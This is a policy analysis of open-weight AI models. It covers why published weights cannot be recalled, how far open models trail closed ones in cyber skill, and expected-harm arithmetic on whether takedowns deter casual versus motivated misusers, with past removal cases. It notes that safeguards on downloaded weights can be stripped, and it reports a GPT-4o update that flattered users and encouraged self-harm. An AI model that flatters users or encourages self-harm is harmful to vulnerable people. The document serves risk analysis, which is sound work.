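# Irreversible risks from open-weight frontier models: judging the harm a small, motivated minority can do

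## What publishing a model's weights means, and why it cannot be undone

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own equipment. Most of the strongest models are hosted models, which means that the developer does not publish the weights, runs the model on servers it controls, and lets people use it through an app or a programming interface.

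If someone discovers after release that a hosted model helps with something dangerous, the provider can alter the model or switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model can take the files off the sites that distribute them, which is called a takedown, but people who already have a copy keep it. Residual access is people's remaining ability to obtain and run the model after a takedown. Developers, hosting platforms and regulators may have to judge how much residual access matters, and the answer depends on the kind of harm. A takedown might end most everyday misuse of a model but barely reduce the risk that a few determined people use it for something catastrophic.

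### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A language model is essentially a very large formula. It takes in text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. The weights are the formula's coefficients, which training adjusts little by little over an enormous body of text. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The weights are stored as files, and anyone who copies the files has most of what the money bought. They usually do not get the training data or the training code, so "open-weight" is a more accurate name for most models with published weights than "open source".

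To run the model, a user loads the weights into the memory of one or more graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic. The main obstacle is having enough memory. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) works out the requirements for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. At the original precision, each weight takes two bytes, so the model fills 810 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a GPU made for data centres, holds 80 gigabytes, so a user needs eleven to load the model and twelve to leave room for the 123 gigabytes of working memory that the longest permitted input requires. Rounding each weight to one byte halves the model's size, and eight H100s are then enough. At about $25,000 each in early 2025, the eight to twelve chips alone cost between $200,000 and $300,000.

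Few individuals will spend that much, but they can rent the same chips from a cloud company, choose a smaller model, or compress this one further, with some loss of quality. Solaiman and colleagues note that a small version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, runs on a personal computer. Small models also improve quickly. According to an August 2025 finding in *Open-weight models*, by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, models small enough for a consumer GPU match the best models of at most a year before. Setting up the software still takes some technical skill, though free tools and ready-made chat interfaces have reduced how much. The money and skill required probably deter someone acting on impulse, but would hardly hinder a group with a budget and a few months to spare.

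Someone who holds the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, on a much smaller set of examples, to improve it at a chosen task. Developers use it to adapt models to legal drafting, medical note-taking or languages the original developer neglected, and this is one of the main benefits of open weights. Adjusting every weight of Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, about four times what it takes to load the model, but some methods need less memory because they train only a small number of added weights and leave the original ones unchanged.

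Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards, which are the training and filters meant to make it refuse harmful requests. Anyone judging the risk from a downloaded copy should therefore assume the safeguards are gone and consider what the model can do without them.

### The controls that a provider loses

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists the ways a provider that keeps the weights to itself can respond to misuse: it can monitor use, limit how much each user may request, look for anomalies, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The paper is a preprint from an advocacy foundation and argues against making frontier models publicly downloadable, but its list is not in dispute. Solaiman and colleagues, whose lead author works at Hugging Face, a platform that distributes open-weight models,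 describe much the same powers over hosted models and the same inability to monitor a copy that someone runs locally.

| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Requests pass through the provider's servers, where staff and software can look for misuse | No request reaches the developer |
| Updating | One change on the servers reaches every user | The developer can publish a new version, and holders of the old one can ignore it |
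| Refusing a user | The provider can limit or close an account | The holder needs no account |
| Withdrawing the model | The provider stops serving it and use ends | The copy goes on working |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the contrast between hosted and open-weight models with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and people have since downloaded it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, though one user may account for many downloads. If evaluators had found a comparable fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a repaired version and urged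 everyone to switch, but it could not have forced them to.

A provider's controls over a hosted model may not work, because monitoring is expensive and some attackers get past the safeguards. A thief could also turn a hosted model into something like an open-weight one by stealing its weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented case as of December 2025. Conversely, many companies offer open-weight models as a service, and each can monitor and exclude its own customers. But the developer no longer controls every copy, so a user whom one company turns away can go to another or download the files.

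### What a takedown can reach

The weights are ordinary data, so a copy is identical to the original, does not wear out, and works without a connection to the developer. One surviving copy is enough to put the model back online, on another site or in another country, and people can also share the files privately. A takedown makes the model harder for new users to find, but it does not remove the copies that already exist.

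Bengio and colleagues write in their report that platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, and that doing so puts a significant barrier in the way of "many casual malicious users". They add that "motivated actors can still obtain copies" if someone has rehosted the model elsewhere or stored it locally. The claim examined here has these two parts, and the support for each is quite different.

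The first half of the statement, that a barrier stops many casual users, is about how people behave, and testing it would require observing how many of them give up. Bengio and colleagues cite only the Hugging Face page of a single model, GPT-4chan, which the platform had withdrawn from download. Casper and colleagues likewise hold that ending service can make a model much less accessible, and Solaiman and colleagues hold that removing weights from platforms can limit malicious users' access. These should not count as three separate findings, because the groups overlap (Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University contributed to all three works) and none of them measured the effect. The idea is plausible, since small obstacles do put off people who want something only mildly, but the size of the effect has to be measured.

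The second half of the claim is much harder to doubt, because it follows almost directly from how copying works. It does depend on someone having copied the model before the takedown and being willing to share it, or on the motivated person having kept their own copy. This is practically certain for a model with millions of downloads. It may not be true of an obscure model that stayed online for an afternoon, and a fast takedown might then achieve more than the general claim suggests. The claim also covers only obtaining a copy. A person who has the files must still be able to run the model, get useful help from it and carry out their plan, and many will fail at one of those steps.

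### How capable the copies are

This matters because the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January of that year. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many standard tests into one number. For each day of the period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the latest date at which the leading model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test results, and it counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them.

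That rule is lenient, and when Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out more than eight months apart, which is another reason to read four months as the low end. Epoch AI gives two more reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions their developers cannot prepare for, and the leading companies do not always release their best models. The newsletter Interconnects AI objects that such indices run every model in the same simple set-up, whereas people use coding models inside specialised software that the developers trained them for.

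A test of one dangerous skill is more useful for judging severe harm than a general index. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published such a test in July 2026, for cyberattacks only. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* first tests models on 70 short exercises in skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws. On these, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. Models must also attack simulated networks from start to finish without help. On one network, which takes 32 steps to conquer and which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic that was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months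 behind closed ones overall, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short exercises, and the networks had no active defenders. It probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It also warns against applying the result to other fields, so the figure gives no guidance on biological weapons, for example. The figure also doesn't imply that open-weight models will soon repeat the large jump in cyber skill that AISI saw in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

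Later, separate tests found a similar gap, perhaps a slightly wider one. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that CAISI and AISI then jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models at attacking software. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capability, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model.

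A lag of this size gives defenders a few months to prepare, which is how AISI uses it. After that, skills close to those a provider could have withdrawn in February are in files that nobody can recall. The lag measures how far open models trail the best closed models, not whether those skills are dangerous. The best closed models may be far above or below the level at which a model gives real help with a severe attack.

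Whether a takedown has worked depends on more than the permanence and quality of the copies. It also depends on which harm is at stake, and in particular on whether causing it takes many people or only one. We then need to know who among the people inclined to cause it still has access, and what the model adds to their other means. With those answers, we can try to estimate the expected harm before deciding what to do about it.

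## Sorting harms by how many people it takes to cause them

Some harms become serious only when many people cause them. One person who uses a language model to write scam messages does limited damage, and it takes thousands to create a national problem. Other harms require only one success. If one group releases an engineered virus that spreads by itself, it hardly matters that a million other people with the same model did not.

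Typical misuse, such as the scams, happens often and does limited harm each time, and the total harm grows with the number of people who commit it. Tail risk is the risk of an event, such as the release of the virus, that is unlikely in any given year but so severe that it can account for most of the expected harm. Taking down a model's download page reduces typical misuse more than tail risk, because the people who give up when the page disappears are probably not the people who would have released the virus.

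### Expected harm, group by group

The expected harm from a model is the average over everything that might happen in a year, in which likelier outcomes count for more. To estimate it, one can divide the users into groups whose members behave alike, work out what each group contributes, and add up the results:

*expected harm = sum over all groups of (number of people with access × attempts per person per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × severity of a success)*

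The rate of attempts depends mostly on what people want, and for nearly all users it is zero. The chance of success depends on the attackers' skill and equipment and on the quality of the defences. Severity can be measured in any unit, such as dollars or deaths, as long as the unit is the same for every group.

Two groups matter for a takedown. Casual users would use a model for harm only if it were easy. The motivated minority are the few people who want to cause severe harm and will spend time, money or effort to obtain the means. A group's retention rate is the share of its members who still have access after the takedown.

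A takedown multiplies the number of people in each group by that group's retention rate. If the other three factors stay the same, the share of the harm that remains is the average of these retention rates, weighted by how much of the harm each group caused before the takedown. If a hundred people cause all of a particular harm, only their retention rate matters, even if millions of other people lose access.

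For scams, the sum is enough, because this month's losses add to last month's. For a catastrophe, people usually want to know the probability that it happens at all. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, calculated this to estimate how long a civilisation capable of signalling to other stars is likely to last. He assumed that each of E actors can end civilisation and has the same small probability P of doing so in a given year, on purpose or by accident. Civilisation survives the year only if none of them does, which has probability (1 − P)^E, and it survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(E × y). The median time until civilisation ends is about 0.7 / (E × P) years, so doubling the number of actors halves it. Sotos also notes that one can add up subgroups, each with its own E and P.

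*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) puts numbers into this formula. About 180,000 people wrote five or more scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ended civilisation, the median wait for such a plague would be 3.8 years. With 2,755 such actors, it would be 251 years. These figures are worth very little as forecasts, because the one-in-a-million chance is an assumption and writing five articles on genetics does not show that someone could make and spread a plague. Sotos counts only actors who can do the whole job, including delivery, so he puts the number for nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, although bomb designs are fairly well known. Even so, when each actor's chance is tiny, the danger is proportional to the number of actors who both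 can and might act.

### An example with two groups

Suppose an open-weight model has 1,000,000 casual users and 100 motivated ones. After a takedown, 2% of the casual users and 95% of the motivated ones still have access. These numbers are illustrative, and real retention rates would have to be measured.

The first case is a frequent harm, of which each casual user causes 1 unit a year and each motivated user, who works harder at it, causes 100. Before the takedown, the total is 1,000,000 + 10,000 = 1,010,000 units. Afterwards, 20,000 casual users and 95 motivated ones remain, and the total is 20,000 + 9,500 = 29,500 units, a fall of about 97%.

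Suppose that only the motivated users can cause a severe harm, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing it in a given year. With 100 such users, the probability of at least one event in a year is 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1.00%. With 95, it is about 0.95%. The 98% fall in overall access has therefore reduced the yearly probability of the severe event by about 5%. By Sotos's formula, the median wait for the event lengthens from 69 years to 73.

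To compare the two harms in the same unit, suppose the severe event would cause 100 million units of harm, roughly a century's worth of the frequent harm. Its expected harm is then 1,000,000 units a year before the takedown and 950,000 afterwards. The total for both harms drops from 2,010,000 units to 979,500, so the takedown prevents about half of the expected harm, and the severe event accounts for 97% of what is left. Anyone who counted only reported incidents would see a 97% improvement in almost every year. Estimating the likelihood and size of real events is much harder, but the example only requires that the people who could cause them are mostly people who kept their access.

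### Two ways of judging a policy

| | Typical misuse | Tail risk |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Harm from all acts together | Whether anyone succeeds, and how bad it would be |
| Useful statistic | A total or a rate, such as losses per month | The chance of at least one event in a given period |
| Chance to learn from early cases | Good, because cases are frequent and each is limited | Poor, because the first case may be the disaster |
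| What counts as a successful policy | A large fall in the total, even if some cases continue | A very low chance that even one person succeeds |

The difference in learning is probably the most awkward for a regulator. A platform that removes a model popular with scammers can compare the number of scams before and after. That comparison is hard because data are lacking. Bengio and colleagues find that AI use for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited. Better records would solve this problem.

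Better records would not help much with the severe harm in the example. The probability of a decade without an event was 90% before the takedown and 91% after it, so ten years without one would be almost no evidence of whether the takedown worked. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion piece that also defends the value of open-weight models, warns that their dangers may become clear only after a major misuse. Bengio and colleagues describe a general "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The dilemma is worse for weights that nobody can recall, because the most obvious remedy is gone by the time conclusive data arrive.

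### The apocalyptic residual

The tail-risk argument depends on there being people who would cause a disaster if they could. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He expects that nihilists, extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

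The "apocalyptic residual" is Bostrom's term for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He argues that such people always exist because anyone picked at random has a small chance of wanting this kind of destruction, whether from ideology, grievance or delusion, so a large enough population will include some who do. Threats of punishment do little to deter someone who accepts the cost. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that nobody could deter, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) uses the same reasoning but concludes only that there are almost certainly "at least a handful". Neither work has data on the number, and the gap between their estimates shows how uncertain it is.

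The motivated minority is larger than the apocalyptic residual because it also includes people who want to kill thousands or black out a country but do not want to end civilisation. These people may well be the more pressing worry.

Bostrom also separates how easy an attack is from how many attacks must succeed to bring down civilisation. He imagines a weapon that five semi-skilled people could build with a year's work. If it is one small, bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, although a well-funded terrorist group would become much more dangerous. If it is a germ that can kill billions from a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because one success is enough. At the other extreme, he describes a worse version of global warming, in which vast numbers of people each do slight damage. The authorities can then penalise polluters afterwards and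 tolerate a few who "slip through the cracks".

The number of successful attacks needed to cause a given harm also depends on the defenders. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that attackers have the advantage in biology, because a germ spreads faster than a cure can be developed, and against power grids and water systems, because operators may leave known software flaws open for years. They conclude that a technology should spread widely if it favours defence, but not if it favours attacks that could be catastrophic. Supporters of unrestricted release reply that AI favours defence. If they are right, a legal order to take down a model could raise the chance that an attack succeeds, since companies and hospitals are more likely than criminals to obey it. The argument about the motivated minority is therefore strongest for harms that defenders cannot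 contain in time.

Halving the motivated users in the example with two groups halves the yearly probability, but Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from easily available weapons of mass destruction by only 5 or 10%. The results differ because he assumes a technology so easy that people in the residual will use it, and is unsure how many of them it would take to devastate civilisation. It takes one if each can kill billions of people, and very many if each can kill a million. He treats every order of magnitude in between as about equally likely. Halving the residual helps only if the number required lies between half its old size and its full old size, an interval of 0.3 orders of magnitude. That interval covers 10% of the possible range if the range spans three orders of magnitude, and 5% if it spans six.

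The example has a similar limit. If each of the 100 motivated users had a 5% chance of succeeding each year, the chance of at least one success in a year would be over 99%, and removing half of the users would only lower it to 92%. Taking access away from some motivated users helps most while the harmful task is still hard.

The residual may also not be a fixed group. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković compares it to the richest 1%, whose membership changes every year, and argues that totalitarian regimes and ideologies produce a significant fraction of its members. His main illustration is a fictional astrophysicist who turns against humanity after the Cultural Revolution destroys her family, so this is a hypothesis without much evidence yet. But turnover matters for takedowns, because someone who first thinks of mass murder two years after a model disappeared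 from the hosting sites may have no copy and would have to find one.

### Prolific offenders and accidental disasters

So far, casual users have caused most of the frequent harm and only motivated users have caused severe harm, but either pattern could change.

A criminal business can run scams full time, so it has a strong reason to keep a copy of a useful model. Suppose each of the 100 motivated users in the example causes 10,000 units of the frequent harm instead of 100, so that together they cause as much as the million casual users. The takedown then reduces the total from 2,000,000 units to 970,000, a fall of about half, compared with 97% before. The harm is still frequent and limited per act, but the takedown prevents a much smaller share of it. Data on AI-enabled fraud are thin even for the total, so estimates of the heaviest users' share are mostly guesswork.

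Conversely, a severe harm may happen without anyone intending it. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, points out that a dangerous tool causes a catastrophe only in combination with a person who misuses it, and that this can happen "through error or terror". Hendrycks and colleagues warn that one person might be enough to lose control of a capable AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, by releasing it without safeguards. Suppose that each casual user in the example has a 1 in 100 million chance a year of causing the severe event by accident. Across a million people, that adds up to as much risk as the 100 motivated users pose. The yearly probability is then 1.98% before the takedown and 0.97% afterwards, because the takedown removes the casual users, who accounted for about half of the risk.

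A more reliable way to sort harms is to ask how much of each would remain if only the few hundred most persistent users still had the model. Very little of the harm from amateur scams would remain, but most of the harm from scams run by organised crime may remain, as would probably nearly all of the harm from a deliberate biological attack.

### Few who want it, or few who can do it

A harm can be rare because hardly anyone wants to cause it, or because those who want to cannot. The historical record looks much the same in both cases, with few attempts and almost no successes. But the implications for a published model differ, because it can supply knowledge and skill much more easily than the desire to cause harm.

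Kallenborn and Ackerman give evidence for both explanations. They study terrorists who want to wipe out humanity or bring down civilisation, and find that these groups' ambitions have far exceeded their capability. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and even a machine to cause earthquakes. Its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed thirteen people and injured thousands, but fell far short of those ambitions. The cult seems to have been limited by skill, since its motive was plain.

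But they also argue that destruction on this scale is currently much harder for an individual than for a group, and that the members of a group usually have to share the motive. Few ideologies support such destruction. Some religious movements hold that a corrupt world must perish to make way for a better one, and some extreme environmentalists want to rid the planet of people. They add the philosophical view that ending all life would be a mercy because it would end suffering, though no violent group has explicitly adopted it. They conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause harm on this scale, at least in the near to medium term. This conclusion is about the end of civilisation, and it is less reassuring about an attack that kills fifty thousand people, which takes less skill and fits more ideologies.

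A capable model might weaken both limits, because a person with expert help from a computer has less need to recruit experts who share the cause. Dario Amodei, in the essay covered by Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*, predicts that AI will give the "disturbed loner" who wants to kill the capability of a PhD virologist. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly expect that a group like Aum Shinrikyo could do far more damage with AI assistance. Both predictions come from people who favour restrictions, and Amodei's company sells access to closed models, so the predictions need testing like any others.

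The risk a model adds depends on how many motivated people could already attempt the harm. Suppose only two of the 100 motivated users could attempt the severe harm without the model, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance a year. The yearly probability is then 0.02%, and after decades without an event an observer might reasonably conclude that nobody wants to do it. If the model gives the other 98 the same ability, the probability rises fifty-fold to 1.00%, even though no more people want to cause harm. A takedown with 95% retention lowers it only to 0.95%. If instead all 100 had the skill from the start, the model added nothing, and deleting every copy would leave the probability at 1.00%.

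When few people are able to cause a harm, the authorities also have a better idea of whom to watch. Bostrom notes that as long as a dangerous technique requires special equipment and training, the people who could use it may all work in one kind of laboratory, and screening job applicants more closely can reduce the risk for some years. This screening loses much of its value once a downloadable model can do the specialists' work.

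### Motivated people who give up

The assumption that 95% of the motivated users keep their access is also open to doubt. It fits a patient, well-funded organisation much better than a lone attacker in a crisis. In a passage reproduced in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei writes that most individual bad actors are disturbed people who behave unpredictably and irrationally, and that the unskilled among them might gain the most from AI. His "disturbed loner" lacks both the skill and the discipline to kill on a large scale. A model can explain virology to him, but after a takedown he first has to find a copy and get it running. The people a model would help most may therefore be the most likely to abandon the attempt.

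This is plausible, but how many would give up is unknown and depends on how others distribute the surviving copies. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish releasing a model from making it accessible, and note that a good user interface makes a model more accessible to malicious people with low computer literacy. A file that takes three evenings to configure would stop some impulsive people, but far fewer if a volunteer packaged it as an app that opens with a double click.

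Suppose, then, that only 40% of the motivated users keep their access, and everything else in the original example stays the same.

| | Before the takedown | After, 95% of motivated users retained | After, 40% of motivated users retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with access | 1,000,100 | 20,095 (down 98%) | 20,040 (down 98%) |
| Frequent harm per year | 1,010,000 units | 29,500 units (down 97%) | 24,000 units (down 98%) |
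| Chance of a severe event in a year | 1.00% | 0.95% | 0.40% |
| Chance of a severe event in ten years | 9.5% | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| Median wait for a severe event | 69 years | 73 years | 173 years |

With 40% retention, the takedown prevents more than half of the severe risk. A measure that did this with few drawbacks would be well worth taking, even though the remaining danger would be unacceptable in most industries. The claim that takedowns are useless against determined people is too strong if many of those people are less determined than they look.

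The 40% figure could still overstate the takedown's benefit, because it treats the 100 motivated users as equally dangerous. Sotos considers the extreme case of a single actor who acquires the means in order to use them and is certain to do so, in which case the number of other actors makes no difference. In a milder, more realistic case, one of the 40 people who keep their access accounts for half of the original risk from all 100, and the yearly probability falls only to about 0.70%. The more persistent users are probably also more dangerous, since the patience that helps someone find a copy of the model also helps with the rest of the plan.

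The two outcomes in the table differ by 55 people out of more than a million. Neither download counts nor reports of everyday misuse would show which outcome had occurred, since the misuse reports fall by nearly the same amount in both.

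## Measuring what a takedown removes

The retention rates used so far, 2% for casual users and either 95% or 40% for motivated ones, were assumptions. Nobody can look up the real rates for a given model, but five observations help estimate them: how many people downloaded the model before the takedown, how soon someone re-uploaded it, how many mirrors (copies under other accounts or on other sites) and modified versions exist, how long a newcomer takes to find a working copy, and how much that copy costs to run.

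### People who kept a copy and people who must find one

After a takedown, a person has access either because they kept a copy or because they can find one. Let *h* be the share of a group who kept a copy, and *f* the chance that someone without a copy gets one running before giving up. Then

*retention rate = h + (1 − h) × f*

The number of downloads before removal is evidence about *h*, and the other four observations are mostly evidence about *f*. Someone who used the model every day through a company's website but never downloaded it has to search for a copy like everyone else.

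*f* depends on how long it takes to find and set up a copy compared with how long the person keeps trying. Suppose the members of a group are equally likely to give up in each hour and last *m* hours on average. If getting a working copy takes *T* hours, the share who last long enough is e^(−T/m). Suppose, for example, that casual users last 1 hour on average and 2% of them kept a copy, while motivated users last 100 hours on average and 30% of them kept one.

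| Time needed to get a working copy | Casual users who retain access | Motivated users who retain access |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 61% | over 99% |
| 6 hours | 2% | 96% |
| 60 hours | 2% | 68% |

With a six-hour search, the rates are close to those in the earlier two-group example. If someone then posts a convenient copy on a popular site, the search takes only half an hour and most casual users come back. A takedown can therefore keep everyday misuse down only while convenient copies stay off popular sites, though it doesn't need to eliminate every copy.

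Motivated users begin to drop out in large numbers only when the search takes days. Lengthening it from 6 hours to 60 removes more than a quarter of the motivated users who remained at 6 hours, but it has no noticeable effect on casual users because nearly all of them have already left. Reports of everyday misuse would not show the difference, so a platform that relied on them might well stop takedowns too early.

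The patience figures are invented, and patience is hard to measure among people who plan a serious crime. The time needed to find and run a copy of the withdrawn model is much easier to measure. A platform can time a few people of different skill levels as they try, and repeat the test every month. It should also record the cost of running the copy, since the hardware may exclude some people whether or not the model is taken down.

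### From downloads to people

Estimates of *h* usually start from the download count, which is often mistaken for a number of people. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), a survey of Hugging Face models whose safeguards someone has weakened or removed, explains why the two differ. Hugging Face counts downloads for each repository, the folder that holds a model's files, but doesn't publish a count of users. Someone who runs a model on a newly rented cloud machine every morning adds a download each day. The counts can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, and some repositories hide their counts.

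People can also inflate the download counter on purpose. In spring 2026 someone uploaded a fake version of a privacy tool that OpenAI had published with open weights. It reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours, before the platform disabled it. The files installed a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports a suspicion that most of the downloads and likes were faked to win people's trust. An analyst who relied on the counter would have concluded that about a quarter of a million people held a copy.

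In the same episode, investigators found six more repositories with similar malicious code, including one with "uncensored" in its name. Anyone who looks for an unofficial copy of a model after a takedown runs some risk of downloading malware instead. A careful person can check the files against a published fingerprint of the originals, if one exists, or open them on a spare machine. A casual user probably does neither, and may be put off by the first bad experience.

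For severe harms, the number of people who hold a copy matters less than whether at least one of them is willing to share it. If each of *n* people who downloaded the model has a probability *p* of keeping and re-uploading it, the probability that nobody does is (1 − p)^n. With *p* at 1%, that is 37% after 100 downloads and 0.004% after 1,000. At that rate, a takedown can be complete after a few dozen downloads but has almost no chance of being complete after a few thousand. This assumes that people decide independently, which is only roughly true, because news of a deletion prompts some to share a copy they would otherwise have forgotten.

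Most models attract little attention. In *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025) collected data on 1,122,334 models published on Hugging Face between May 2022 and December 2024, and only 8.5% had received any comment or proposed change. They also cite earlier research in which fewer than 1% of models accounted for most downloads. Deleting a typical model promptly may therefore remove it for good. But the models that would help with something dangerous are likely to be among the capable ones, which people copy immediately.

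Choksi and colleagues also find that activity around most models fades quickly as newer ones replace them. This complicates any before-and-after comparison. If use of a model falls by half in the three months after a takedown, some of that fall would have happened anyway, and a platform can estimate how much only by tracking a similar model that stayed online.

### What happened in earlier cases

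GPT-4chan shows how little we can learn about retention from a well-known removal. In the summer of 2022, the YouTuber and researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on a published collection of more than 130 million posts from an extremist section of the forum 4chan. He uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it with one click or try it in the browser. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how the platform's chief executive, Clément Delangue, intervened after three days. He offered to leave the model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the browser demonstration and one-click deployment. Staff later decided to block access completely.

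Delangue's first offer would have hindered only casual users, since the files would have remained available to anyone who knew how to use them. The full block went further, but it came after at least three days of publicity and easy downloading, and Gorwa and Veale give no figure for the copies made in that time. The two ingredients were also public, so a competent person who had missed the download could have repeated the training, which a count of copies would not capture.

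Microsoft did no better at containing WizardLM 2 by removing it within hours. Its researchers released the language model in April 2024, describing it as one of the most powerful open models, and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded it before the deletion and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face. The article appeared the week after the release, so the first re-upload took days at most. Speed alone therefore can't be relied on to contain a model, at least one that a famous company has just advertised. We don't know how many people used the re-uploaded copies.

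In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted them on 4chan as a torrent, which lets downloaders share pieces of the files with one another. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but a torrent has no single host that can take it down. Meta knew exactly how many applicants it had approved, but after the leak that number was useless for estimating how many people had access.

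In August 2024, the company Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that had been available for almost two years. Programs that fetched the files from that address stopped working until their developers pointed them to a mirror, such as the one volunteers had set up on Hugging Face itself. Anyone who checked only the old address would have wrongly concluded that the takedown had made the model unavailable.

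Many users of Civitai, a marketplace for image models, shared small add-ons that make an image generator depict a particular real person. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found tens of thousands of them available for download, nearly all depicting women. In May 2025 Civitai banned all such add-ons under pressure from its payment processors, and journalists later found thousands of them re-hosted on Hugging Face. If both counts are roughly right, most of the add-ons did not reappear there. The ban probably hindered people who were browsing for something to misuse, but it helps a woman much less if the add-on depicting her was re-hosted or if her harasser had already saved it.

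| Model | Who acted | How long it had been available | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan (2022) | Hugging Face | More than three days | An unknown number of copies, plus public ingredients for making it again |
| LLaMA (2023) | Meta, by asking sites to remove copies | About a week, to approved researchers, before the leak | Torrent copies |
| WizardLM 2 (2024) | Microsoft | A few hours | Re-uploads on GitHub and Hugging Face |
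| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2024) | Runway | Almost two years | Mirrors, including one on the same platform |
| Add-ons depicting real people (2025) | Civitai | Up to several years | Thousands of re-uploads on Hugging Face |

Copies demonstrably survived in four of the five cases, and nobody has published a count for GPT-4chan. This record is biased, though, because a model deleted before anyone saved it rarely makes the news. The cases show that fast removal can fail, but not how often it does. They also measure whether files survive, whereas retention is about people. If a model is re-uploaded to a major platform, a motivated person can very likely get it, but we still don't know how many casual users will look for it.

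### Copies under other names

Even a thorough search for the original files misses the models that other people have made from them. Compressed and fine-tuned versions usually keep most of the original's abilities, so they should count as copies. A merged model, which blends the weights of several others, is harder to classify and may need testing. An add-on of the kind traded on Civitai does nothing without the base model, so deleting the base model everywhere would disable it. A distilled model is a separate model trained to imitate the original's answers, and it may have learned only some of the original's skills.

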